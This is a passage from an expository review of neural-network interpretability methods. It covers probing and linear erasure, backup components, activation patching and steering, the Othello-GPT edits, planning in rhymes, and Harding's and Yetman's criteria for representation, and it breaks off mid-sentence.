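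LEACE may have done more than remove part-of-speech information in some of these models. In Pythia 6.9B, loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits, while a baseline that uses only word frequency has a loss of 2.66 bits. Removing only part-of-speech information should leave word-frequency information intact, so the loss should not rise above that baseline.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

All three methods remove only what a linear probe can detect, and whether they succeed even at that depends on the measure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank one class above the other, as measured by AUROC, when the class averages are equal. Non-linear classifiers can often detect much more. After Haghighatkhah and colleagues hid gender from linear classifiers, a non-linear one still identified it with 81.6% accuracy, or 85.0% when they used INLP instead.

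A network's later layers are non-linear too, so they may recover a property that linear probes can no longer find. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers above it. The new probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Erasing the property later in the network lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. If an early erasure has little effect on BERT's predictions, this may be because later layers restored the property before BERT used it.

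Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method could hide a property from every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could encode the property cryptographically.

Deleting a property may also be a less reliable test than changing it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, edited subject number in BERT and used separate probes to measure how thoroughly each method changed subject number and how little it changed the number of another noun. INLP and another removal method did worse at every layer than methods that switched the subject to the opposite number. This may be because an activation for a subject that is neither singular nor plural is unlike anything BERT normally computes.

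### Backups

A network can use one part without needing it if another part can take over. This may be why deleting the sub-networks that appeared to compute subject number did so little harm to subject-verb agreement.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed such a takeover in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, each ending just before the answer, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each attention layer, they calculated how much its output directly raised the logit (the score from which the model computes a word's probability) of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced that output with the same layer's output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution, although it should have fallen by at least that much, and by more if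 later layers also depended on the layer's output.

Removing an attention layer caused two changes in later layers that partly compensated for it. Another attention layer often contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit.

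McGrath and colleagues use a simple model to explain how an important component can seem unimportant. Let a component's output x equal its input u, and let the network's output be y = x + f, where f comes from a later component. In *self-repair*, f is 0 as long as x = u, but it becomes u if we change x. In *erasure*, f always equals −x. If u = 3 and we set x to 0, y stays at 3 in self-repair and at 0 in erasure. Ablating x has no effect in either case, although x normally supplies the whole output in self-repair and is always cancelled out in erasure.

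Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that on ordinary training text, models from several families compensate when a single attention head is removed. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied widely from word to word and was sometimes larger than the head's own contribution.

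Some of this compensation comes from rescaling and involves no backup. Before predicting a word, these models divide the final activation by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the activation smaller, so the division amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for up to about 30% of the self-repair, a figure they call rough. They warn that other instances may also be side effects of putting a model into a state that no input would produce.

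A well-studied example of backups occurs when GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It does so partly because three attention heads copy the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name's logit exceeds the wrong one's by 2.57 on average, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

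Testing components one at a time can therefore miss both the main heads and their backups. Gong and colleagues prove that, until the main component is removed, a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of its activation, its influence on the output and the effect of ablating it alone. To find such backups, they ablate each candidate with the main heads in place and again with them removed, and look for candidates whose ablation has a larger effect the second time. This method identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model.

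Backups may not be dormant at all, though. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied these neurons' signal by degrees, with λ = 1 for its normal value, 0 for no signal, and −1 for the value on the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later components supported the correct verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

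E(λ) = own + γλ.

In 52 of the 68, γ was negative, so the component contributed more as the main signal weakened. For example, if own = 1 and γ = −3, the component contributes −2 in the normal model, 1 when the signal is gone, and 4 when the signal is reversed. The component responds to the signal in the same way throughout. It opposes the main neurons in the normal model, and an ablation removes that opposition, which can look like the component compensating for the loss. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. This is hard to reconcile with a component that switches on only when the signal fails.

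The same formula could explain some backups that seem dormant. If own = 3 and γ = −3, the component contributes 0 in the normal model and 3 once the signal is removed.

Ahmad and colleagues also show that common kinds of ablation remove different amounts of signal. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average value corresponds to a different λ on each prompt, and neither reliably gives λ = 0. Two researchers could ablate the same neuron and reach different conclusions because they removed different amounts of its signal.

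Backups are a bigger problem for experiments that remove a component than for those that erase a property from a whole layer. If a researcher removes one attention head, other heads can still read the information from the layer below. Completely erasing a property from every word's activation at some layer leaves later layers with no other source for it, but the erasure may be incomplete, as it apparently was in BERT's early layers. If the researcher erases the property from only one word's activation, the erasure may be incomplete, and later layers may also get the information from other words' activations.

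### Matching brackets

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested small networks on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. To predict the closing bracket, a network has to find that open bracket and identify its type. It could also keep track of depth, the number of brackets currently open, which in this example runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The networks had two layers with one attention head each, and most had 64-dimensional activations. They matched at least 98% of brackets correctly even when paired brackets were ten or more positions apart.

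Probes could partly recover depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values. Yet erasing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy in networks trained on harder versions of the task. Sharma and colleagues also erased directions that encode distance, or how far apart two brackets are in the nested structure. Erasing two of these directions had no effect on accuracy, and erasing eight lowered it by 1.5 points.

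In the second layer, about 98% of the attention from a closing bracket's position went to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that one connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random connection lowered it by only 0.014. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the networks depend on this connection, and that depth and distance can be decoded but are not causally necessary.

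The comparison is less direct than it looks. Blocking the connection removes all the information the network would have received from the opening bracket, including its type, which is the answer. It doesn't show how the network found the right bracket, and depth or distance might have helped.

Sharma and colleagues may have erased depth and distance too late to affect the search for the bracket. They trained their probes on activations from the final layer, after attention had already retrieved the bracket, and their description suggests that they erased at the same point. This timing would also explain an odd result in their controls. Removing two random directions lowered performance by 19.7 points and removing eight lowered it by 48.5, far more than removing the distance directions did. By that stage the network mainly needs the bracket's type. Random directions probably carry some of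 that information, while the distance directions may carry very little.

Another experiment tested how the network searches for the correct bracket. An attention head computes a query for the current position and a key for each position it might attend to, and it attends most where the query and key match best. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.778 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.890 with 32. Directions that seemed irrelevant in the earlier test therefore appear to help the network find the bracket. Some of the drop may reflect general damage to the network, because 32 dimensions are half of the total and Sharma and colleagues did not report a random control.

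Sharma and colleagues also trained four networks of the same design to make verbs agree with their subjects, in simple sentences with up to three distracting nouns. In three of the networks, blocking the second layer's connection between the verb's position and the subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, accuracy collapsed only when they blocked the connection in both layers, because the first layer's attention also carried information about the subject. If they had tested only the second layer of that network, they might have concluded that the network could choose the verb without attending to the subject.

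## Patching and steering activations to change what a network does

Changing a property to a specific new value is a stronger test of whether a network uses it than erasing it, because we can predict the new output. When Hao and Linzen reversed subject number in BERT's representations, the model mostly predicted the opposite verb form, which general damage would be unlikely to cause.

Sometimes we can predict that an edit will improve performance. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which Ravfogel and colleagues found directions in BERT that separate words inside a relative clause, such as "that the teachers admire", from words outside it. They then moved the activation of the masked main verb toward the inside or the outside. If BERT uses clause boundaries to find the verb's subject, moving the verb inside the clause should cause more agreement errors, though damage from the edit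 could also do that. Moving it more firmly outside should cause fewer errors, which damage could not explain.

### Copying an activation from another run

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains patching with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To find where a language model represents the landmark, a researcher runs it on the Louvre prompt, the source, and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, the base, replacing one component's value with the saved one and letting the rest of the computation continue. If "Paris" becomes more likely and "Rome" less likely, that component carries information about the landmark that affects the answer. The component can be a word's whole activation at some layer, the output of one attention head, or a part of the activation picked out by a learned alignment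 map.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Both of these prompts are English statements about a location, so patching between them changes neither the language nor the type of statement. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model represents the language. Similarly, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two politicians, but it will miss any that represent only that the answer should be a country. Patching a component that the model depends on may therefore have no effect, because the component does the same thing on both prompts.

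### Restoring and corrupting

Suppose a model behaves as expected on a "clean" prompt but not on a "corrupted" one. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one is *necessary* to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these tests can give different results, using an example in which components A and B both feed into a third component that produces the behaviour.

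| How the third component works | Restoring A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupting A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| It needs only one of them | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B still works |

Backup components, like those in GPT-2 Small, fit the second row. Restoring a main attention head in a corrupted run can therefore reveal what the head does, even if corrupting it has little effect.

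Restoring one component's output can also be enough to recover a behavior that depends on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and makes "Prize" likely. If we run the model on random words and restore only the neuron's output from the clean run, the model predicts "Prize" again. But that output already reflects what the head did in the clean run, so the result doesn't show that the model can do without the head. Corrupting the head in the clean run would show that it is necessary.

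### Adding a vector

In steering, a researcher adds a vector v to an activation h:

h′ = h + αv.

Researchers can find v by averaging the activations for each of two classes of input and taking the difference. If singular subjects average (−2, −1) and plural subjects average (2, 1), as in the earlier example, then v = (4, 2), which points from singular to plural. For a singular subject with the activation (−1, −2), α = 1 gives (3, 0), and α = 0.5 gives (1, −1). Setting α = 1 moves the average singular activation to the plural average. A larger α overshoots it, and a negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction. Researchers can also take v from a probe's weights, which point in the direction that most increases the probe's score.

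In this example, the original activation differs from the singular average by (1, −1), and the steered activation differs from the plural average by the same amount. So steering with an average difference preserves much of what is specific to a sentence, whereas patching a whole activation replaces all of it. But steering can produce an activation that no input would produce, especially if α is large.

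A successful steering experiment shows that adding the vector v to the activations is sufficient to change the output in that setting. To test whether the network needs the information along v, a researcher would have to remove or corrupt that information.

### Editing an Othello board

The best-known early experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Changing one disc can therefore change which moves are legal.

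Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no description of the board or the rules. The trained model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. This copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

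Non-linear probes could tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer they were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe reported a different board, for example one where a particular white disc was black. They did this in small steps:

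x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where x is the activation, L is the probe's loss when the altered board counts as the correct answer, and α is here the size of the step. Each step moves the activation in the direction that reduces this loss fastest.

They made the edit at layer 4 and again at every later layer. Otherwise, later layers would have picked up information about the original board from unedited activations and partly undone the change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the model's activations to scratch paper, on which several layers gradually fill in the board while others already use it. We may therefore have to edit several layers to control the board, even if we can read it from one.

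If the altered board had N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the model's N most likely moves and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. Each wrong move therefore counts as two errors. On 1,000 altered boards that could arise in a legal game, the edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12, or from 134 wrong moves per 100 boards to about 6. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially good evidence that the model computes legal moves from a representation of the board, because its training data could not have included any game that led to those boards.

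Linear probes had error rates above 20% in this study. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that they did badly because Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Since the players alternate, the direction that marks a black disc on one turn marks a white disc on the next, so no single direction can represent black throughout the game. Linear probes trained to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy.

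Nanda and colleagues then edited the board by adding one of these directions at every layer. Changing a disc's owner this way averaged 0.10 errors, about as good as Li and colleagues' more complicated method. Removing a disc averaged 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for Li and colleagues' method and 2.73 with no edit. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it reduced the average from 1.69 errors to 0.49, so this direction also affects the predicted moves, though the edit was less reliable.

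Later studies extended these results to other models and rules. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained models on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Editing the model's representation of the board in this variant worked almost as well with probes trained on ordinary Othello as with probes trained on the variant itself, even though the two sets of probe directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67 (where 1 means identical). Chawla and colleagues conclude that the model shares a representation of the board between the games. The result also means that a successful edit doesn't show that the network itself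 uses that exact direction.

### Following the curve

A straight line may be the wrong route from one value of a concept to another. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" At layer 28, they averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages lay around a loop in the order of the week, and Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through them. (A curve or curved surface of this kind is called a manifold.)

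They then set the activation to a series of points between two days' averages, h₀ and h₁, following one of two paths. As t goes from 0 to 1, the straight path is

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁,

which is the same as adding a growing multiple of h₁ − h₀. For the curved path, let u be a position along the fitted curve and s(u) the activation at that position. Then

h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁),

where u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two days.

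If the days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre and between about 0.8 and 1.2 from every day of the week. The midpoint of the curve is on the circle, between Tuesday and Wednesday.

On the curved path, the model's answers changed smoothly from each day to the next. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that are not adjacent, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". They found the same pattern for months, letters and ages. Near the middle of the straight path, words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any single answer. They also measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without intervention. Summed over the path, this distance for weekdays was 0.93 with straight steering and 0.34 with curved steering. Across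 the four tasks, it was on average 2.8 times as large with straight steering as with curved steering.

Testing only the final answer would have missed this difference, since both paths end at the same activation. But part of the result is unsurprising, because the fitted curve passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, where we would expect the model to give those answers.

A second experiment avoids most of this difficulty by working in reverse. Wurgaft and colleagues started with a smooth sequence of output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found followed the fitted curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 (1 is a perfect match). The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24. They limited the search to 32 dimensions of the space in which they had fitted the curve, which may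 have made a match easier to find.

The same approach works for concepts with two dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues gave a model sequences of words produced by a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, from which it could learn each word's position. They could then steer its predictions along a row or a column while hardly changing the other coordinate. *Curveball Steering* (2026) supports the general idea using artificial data with adjustable curvature. Straight steering worked less well as the curvature increased and eventually failed, while steering that followed the curve remained stable.

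Given these results, a model may still use a concept even if steering along a straight line produces nonsense. The vector may have moved the model's activations to a region they never normally occupy.

### Planning a rhyme

Recent experiments use patching and steering to test whether language models plan ahead. A probe can often predict a later word from an earlier activation, but that is weak evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's future outputs even though the task requires no plan.

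Hanna and Ameisen argue that a representation of a planned word must cause the model both to produce that word later and to choose earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". If it chooses "an" because it represents the coming word, it is planning in this sense.

Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using separate networks called transcoders to break down parts of the models' computation into features. Some features represented "accountant" before the model had written the article before it. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where the model had failed. Multiplying random features did not help.

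The "accountant" features might have promoted "an" directly. To check, Hanna and Ameisen changed them again while keeping all other features at their original values. The effects became much weaker, and strengthening the features now hurt as often as it helped. The features apparently work partly through other features that represent the choice between "a" and "an", as we would expect if the planned word helps to select the article.

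The results for rhymes were more mixed. Earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the end of a line and prepares for it. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and changing its representation of "rabbit" changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen similarly intervened on the Qwen models at the end of a couplet's first line, suppressing the features for its rhyme and strengthening those for a different rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas without steering they used the original rhyme about 60% of the time.

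Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, but this alone doesn't show that those words helped set up the new rhyme. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the steered and unsteered versions of the second line, then had the model complete each while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered line was no better at setting it up. Larger models showed signs of shorter-range planning. For example, strengthening a feature for "night" while a model wrote a story sometimes led it to write the whole phrase "in the night".

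Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used patching to find where models store information about a rhyme. One prompt's first line ended with "fright" and another's with "fear". When they copied an activation for "fear" into the "fright" run, the second line became "and hoped that someone would appear". In larger models, probes could predict the rhyme from the line break, before the second line began. Yet patching the line break had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where it produced the new rhyme 63% of the time at the best layer. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, although patching the rhyming word worked well in both. Steering with average differences at α = 1.5 gave the same pattern.

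Ma and Rui note that the state at the line break might affect Gemma's output only when someone inserts it artificially. Another of their results is some evidence against this. From around layer 30, patching the rhyming word largely stopped working in Gemma, just as patching the line break began to work. If the original rhyme survives a change to the rhyming word's activation, it must depend on information stored elsewhere, and the line break is the obvious candidate. However, the patching rates come from only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui also measured only the final rhyme, so they did not test whether the state at the line break shapes the words before the rhyme, which Hanna and Ameisen also require.

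Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, studied a larger unit, the next event in a story. Probes could predict whether the event would change a relationship between characters. At one steering strength in OLMo-3.1-32B, adding the probe's direction throughout the story raised the proportion of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the proportion by 24. Doubling the strength increased both effects but made some stories repetitive or incoherent. In Gemma-4-31B, steering in either direction reduced the proportion of these events and often ruined the text, although the probe was about as accurate as OLMo's.

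Jung and colleagues steered OLMo at every step and measured the mix of events in the whole story, so even the OLMo result is not evidence that the model was planning the next event. They caution that it does not establish what the direction does when the model writes without steering.

### Pushing the output without changing what the network registers

A vector that reliably changes a network's output may not be one the network ordinarily uses to register the property. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests one reason. A language model's last step converts its final activation into a score for each word, and this step is approximately linear. If v points in a direction that this step converts into a high score for "are", adding v makes "are" more likely after any sentence, even though the model might still represent the subject as singular. The paper also describes concepts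 that are present in the activations but are not aligned with the output in this way, and steering along them has no effect.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a case in which detection and control relied on different directions in a model's activations. One direction perfectly distinguished fake cases from real ones, with an AUROC of 1. The direction that made the model refuse, and so avoid hallucinating, distinguished them with an AUROC of only about 0.7. For output format, however, a single direction both detected and controlled the behaviour almost perfectly.

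Steering can even do the opposite of what the probe suggests. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports 15 model-concept pairs in which a direction detected the concept well, but adding it made the model express the concept less. This could happen if the direction belongs to a component that opposes the concept, like those Ahmad and colleagues found working against the main neurons. Such a component would be most active when the concept is present, so a probe could use it to detect the concept, but strengthening it would weaken the concept's effect.

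Patching can mislead in a similar way, by changing the output through parts of the network that are normally inactive.

The Othello experiments avoid some of these problems. Nanda and colleagues chose directions for how well they revealed the board, and adding them produced the legal moves of the altered board. A vector that only promoted one move would not do this, since changing a disc can make some moves legal and others illegal. But their edits do not show how the model normally chooses its moves. In the second half of the game, Othello-GPT often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the represented board late in the game still worked, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has several circuits for finding legal moves, and that a simpler one may be enough when few squares are empty. If so, an edit to the represented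 board can determine the moves even in positions where the model would normally find them another way.

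## Conditions an intervention must meet to show use

An edit to a network's activations can leave some of the targeted information in place or change other information, and either fault makes the result hard to interpret. In her account of what it takes for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input, Harding describes what an ideal edit would do. Her three criteria for representation are information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation, and she gives a test for each. She offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strict necessary and sufficient conditions.

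### Probes as stand-ins for the network

Harding's test for whether activations bear information about a property Z is simply whether a probe can predict Z well enough on new inputs.

To test for use, we need to reduce the information about Z that is available to the later layers, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output gets worse. This is difficult because we don't know how the later layers extract that information. We know every multiplication they perform, but they don't produce an explicit label, such as "singular, 99%", that we could find and edit. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the network's own method of extracting Z from its activations. No single probe is sure to match that method, so she requires an edit to have the right effect on every successful probe that could plausibly resemble it.

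She suggests that a plausible probe should be linear, because there is some evidence that networks read information linearly, and no larger than its accuracy requires. A large probe that memorises individual words, like the ones Hewitt and Liang worried about, would be a poor stand-in for the network's later layers. Both limits are provisional, since those layers may read Z non-linearly.

Let h be the original activation and h̃ the edited one, and let g be a probe for Z. H is entropy, here the uncertainty in a probe's prediction. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. Harding's conditions are then:

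- *Ablate:* H(g(h̃)) > H(g(h)) for every plausible probe g for Z. The edit makes all these probes less certain about Z.
- *Control:* D(g′(h) ‖ g′(h̃)) ≈ 0 for every plausible probe g′ for any other property. The edit leaves their predictions almost unchanged.
- *Modify:* D(q ‖ g(h̃)) < D(q ‖ g(h)) for every plausible probe g for Z, where q is a chosen set of probabilities. The edit moves the predictions towards q.

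An *ablate intervention* meets the first two conditions, and a *modify intervention* meets the last two. A *correct intervention* is a modify intervention in which q is the true label.

For example, if a probe assigns "singular" a probability of 0.99, its uncertainty is 0.08 bits. Lowering that probability to 0.7 raises the uncertainty to 0.88 bits, which meets the ablate condition for this probe. Reversing the prediction, so that "plural" has a probability of 0.99, leaves the uncertainty at 0.08 bits. Hao and Linzen's reversal of subject number is therefore closer to a modify intervention in which q assigns the opposite number a probability of 1.

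According to Harding, a network uses the information about Z on a given input if an ablate intervention makes its output worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1% after a singular subject. If it relies on the subject's grammatical number, removing that information should bring the two closer to 50% each. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural, which suggests that the edit damaged something else.

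### Repairing a misread word

To test whether an activation misrepresents Z, the correct intervention moves the activation towards the true label while holding everything else fixed. The activation misrepresents Z if this improves the output in an expected way.

Harding illustrates this with a hypothetical error. BERT has been trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One proposed explanation is that BERT has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb, as in "She waltzes across the room." Suppose a part-of-speech probe gives "verb" a probability of 0.8 and "noun" 0.2. The true label gives "noun" a probability of 1, so the divergence from it is −log₂ 0.2, or 2.32 bits. An edit that raises "noun" to 0.9 reduces the divergence to 0.15 bits. If the other plausible probes give similar results, and the outputs of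 probes for other properties hardly change, the edit is a correct intervention. If the proposed explanation is right, BERT should then give "grammatical" a higher probability.

A rise in that probability would not be enough to show use, because the edit might make BERT more likely to accept any sentence. We could check by making the same edit to "She waltzes across the room." Since "waltzes" is a verb in that sentence, pushing its activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to reject the sentence.

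*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an earlier experiment that made this kind of correction. Researchers trained a probe for number agreement on an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time. When the model was failing at agreement, they used the probe to adjust its activations, and its accuracy improved. This is good evidence that the adjusted activations affect agreement, but weaker evidence that they had misrepresented number. Strengthening the signal for the right answer could also help a model that represented number correctly but gave it too little weight.

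Other methods approximate these interventions to different degrees. INLP approximates an ablate intervention for linear probes, but it makes them completely uncertain when any increase in uncertainty would do, so it probably changes more than it has to. Li and colleagues' Othello edits moved activations until a probe reported a different board, which approximates a modify intervention but relies on a single kind of probe. Harding suggests improving such edits by penalising changes in other probes' predictions. The edit would then minimise

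CE(q, g(h̃)) + Σ λ_Y CE(g_Y(h), g_Y(h̃)),

where CE is cross-entropy, the sum runs over the other properties Y, and λ_Y sets how much each one matters.

Activation patching can be done without a probe, but it relies on assumptions about what the network represents. If two sentences differ only in their subject's number, copying an activation from one to the other is meant to change number and nothing else. Harding points out that this assumes the network represents number correctly on the source sentence and everything else in the same way on both. We can't take that for granted when it is what we are trying to find out.

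### Properties that cannot stay fixed

If the control condition is taken literally, no intervention could meet it for all other properties. Let Y be the subject's number and gender together, with the four values singular masculine, singular feminine, plural masculine and plural feminine. Suppose a probe for Y gives each plural value a probability of 0.45 and each singular value 0.05. Adding the two plural probabilities gives a probe for number, with a probability of 0.9 for "plural". The control condition requires all four probabilities to stay the same, so the probability of "plural" must stay at 0.9 too. The edit therefore can't make this number probe less certain, or move it towards "singular", without changing the output of the probe for Y.

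This argument assumes that the summed probe is a plausible stand-in for how the network reads number. If it is, the same problem arises for any decodable property that determines the subject's number, such as which noun the subject is ("author" or "authors").

The natural fix is to control only for properties that could stay the same while number changes. Researchers could then control for gender but not for the combination of number and gender, which changes whenever number does. Harding accepts that researchers can control for only a limited list of properties, which they should draw from plausible explanations of the network's behaviour. She recommends a generous list because she thinks controlling for redundant properties does no harm. But it can, since controlling for the combination of number and gender would rule out every edit.

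Correlated properties, such as the subject's number and the number of the coming verb, are harder to deal with. Researchers can sometimes find inputs where the correlation doesn't hold and run their experiments on those. When they can't, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of the two properties the activations represent.

She treats all these conditions as ideals that experiments approximate, so the evidence for a representation comes in degrees. Researchers can train several probes for each property and treat them as a sample of the plausible ones. They can prefer small edits, which are less likely to disturb properties they did not check. They can also compare the side effects of their edits with those of random edits of the same size, much as Elazar and colleagues compared erasures with removing random directions.

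### Accurate information, badly used

Defining use by whether erasing information makes the output worse creates a different problem, because a network can use information in ways that cause errors. Suppose a model partly matches the verb to the nearest noun. In "The key to the cabinets", its activations correctly indicate that the nearest noun is plural, which makes "are" more likely. Erasing that information would improve the output, so by Harding's definition the model does not use it here, even though it causes the mistake. In "The keys to the cabinets", the same information makes the correct verb more likely. Erasing it could make the output worse, and the model would then count as using it.

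Whether a model uses some information shouldn't depend on whether the information helps. The test for misrepresentation doesn't cover this case either, because the activations represent the nearest noun accurately and there is nothing to correct. It would be better to say that a network uses information if ablating that information changes the network's output in an expected way, for better or worse.

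Even this broader definition would miss some uses, because the output may hardly change if a backup component takes over. Harding suggests looking at the next layer as well as the final output, by applying the network's last step to that layer's activations to see which words they would make most likely. An edit might have a clear effect there before later layers compensate for it.

### Whether a representation must be able to misrepresent

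In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman (2025) agrees with much of Harding's account but drops the misrepresentation criterion. He proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. By "robust" he means that the behaviour would survive small changes in circumstances.

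Harding wants representation to help explain a system's successes and misrepresentation to help explain its failures. Yetman replies that neither explains anything alone, because the result also depends on how the system uses the representation. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost, and a map that is wrong about everything except the highways will still work for a driver who only uses highways.

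The first map also supports the broader definition of use, since the lost traveller is using the map. The second shows that an activation could misrepresent a property without harming the output. Correcting it would then not improve the output, so Harding's test would miss the error. She says herself that misrepresentation usually worsens performance, but not always, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires a correction to improve the output.

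These examples are less damaging to the criterion itself, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle. The map that is wrong about most of Toronto misrepresents the city even if the driver doesn't get lost. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep the criterion for a different reason: "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent." Yetman objects that knowledge is a kind of representation that can't be false. But we may just call certain representations "knowledge" when they are accurate, in which case a state of the same kind could still have been false.

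Ayonrinde and Jaburi also differ from Harding in how they test for misrepresentation. Harding corrects an existing error, while they would create one by patching in information that makes the network mistake an input for one that has the property. This is much easier, but it makes the criterion less demanding. Any edit that reliably makes a model treat a singular subject as plural would pass, including edits that researchers already treat as evidence of use. Correcting the model's own mistakes also tests whether misrepresentation explains errors the model makes without interference.

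Yetman also disagrees with Harding's view that activations represent a property relative to a particular task. Yetman thinks this view leaves out some of what representations are supposed to explain, since a map of Toronto helps its owner travel between any two points in the city. If a direction stands for the subject's number, we might similarly expect it to matter for pronouns as well as verbs, which an experiment on verbs alone would not test.

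### Completeness and selectivity

Canby and colleagues measured how close several methods come to making an ideal edit in BERT. In their tests, such an edit would change the subject's grammatical number but not that of another noun just before the hidden verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". They used separate probes to check the results.

*Completeness* measures how fully an edit changes the targeted property. If P is the checking probe's prediction after the edit and P* is the intended one, then

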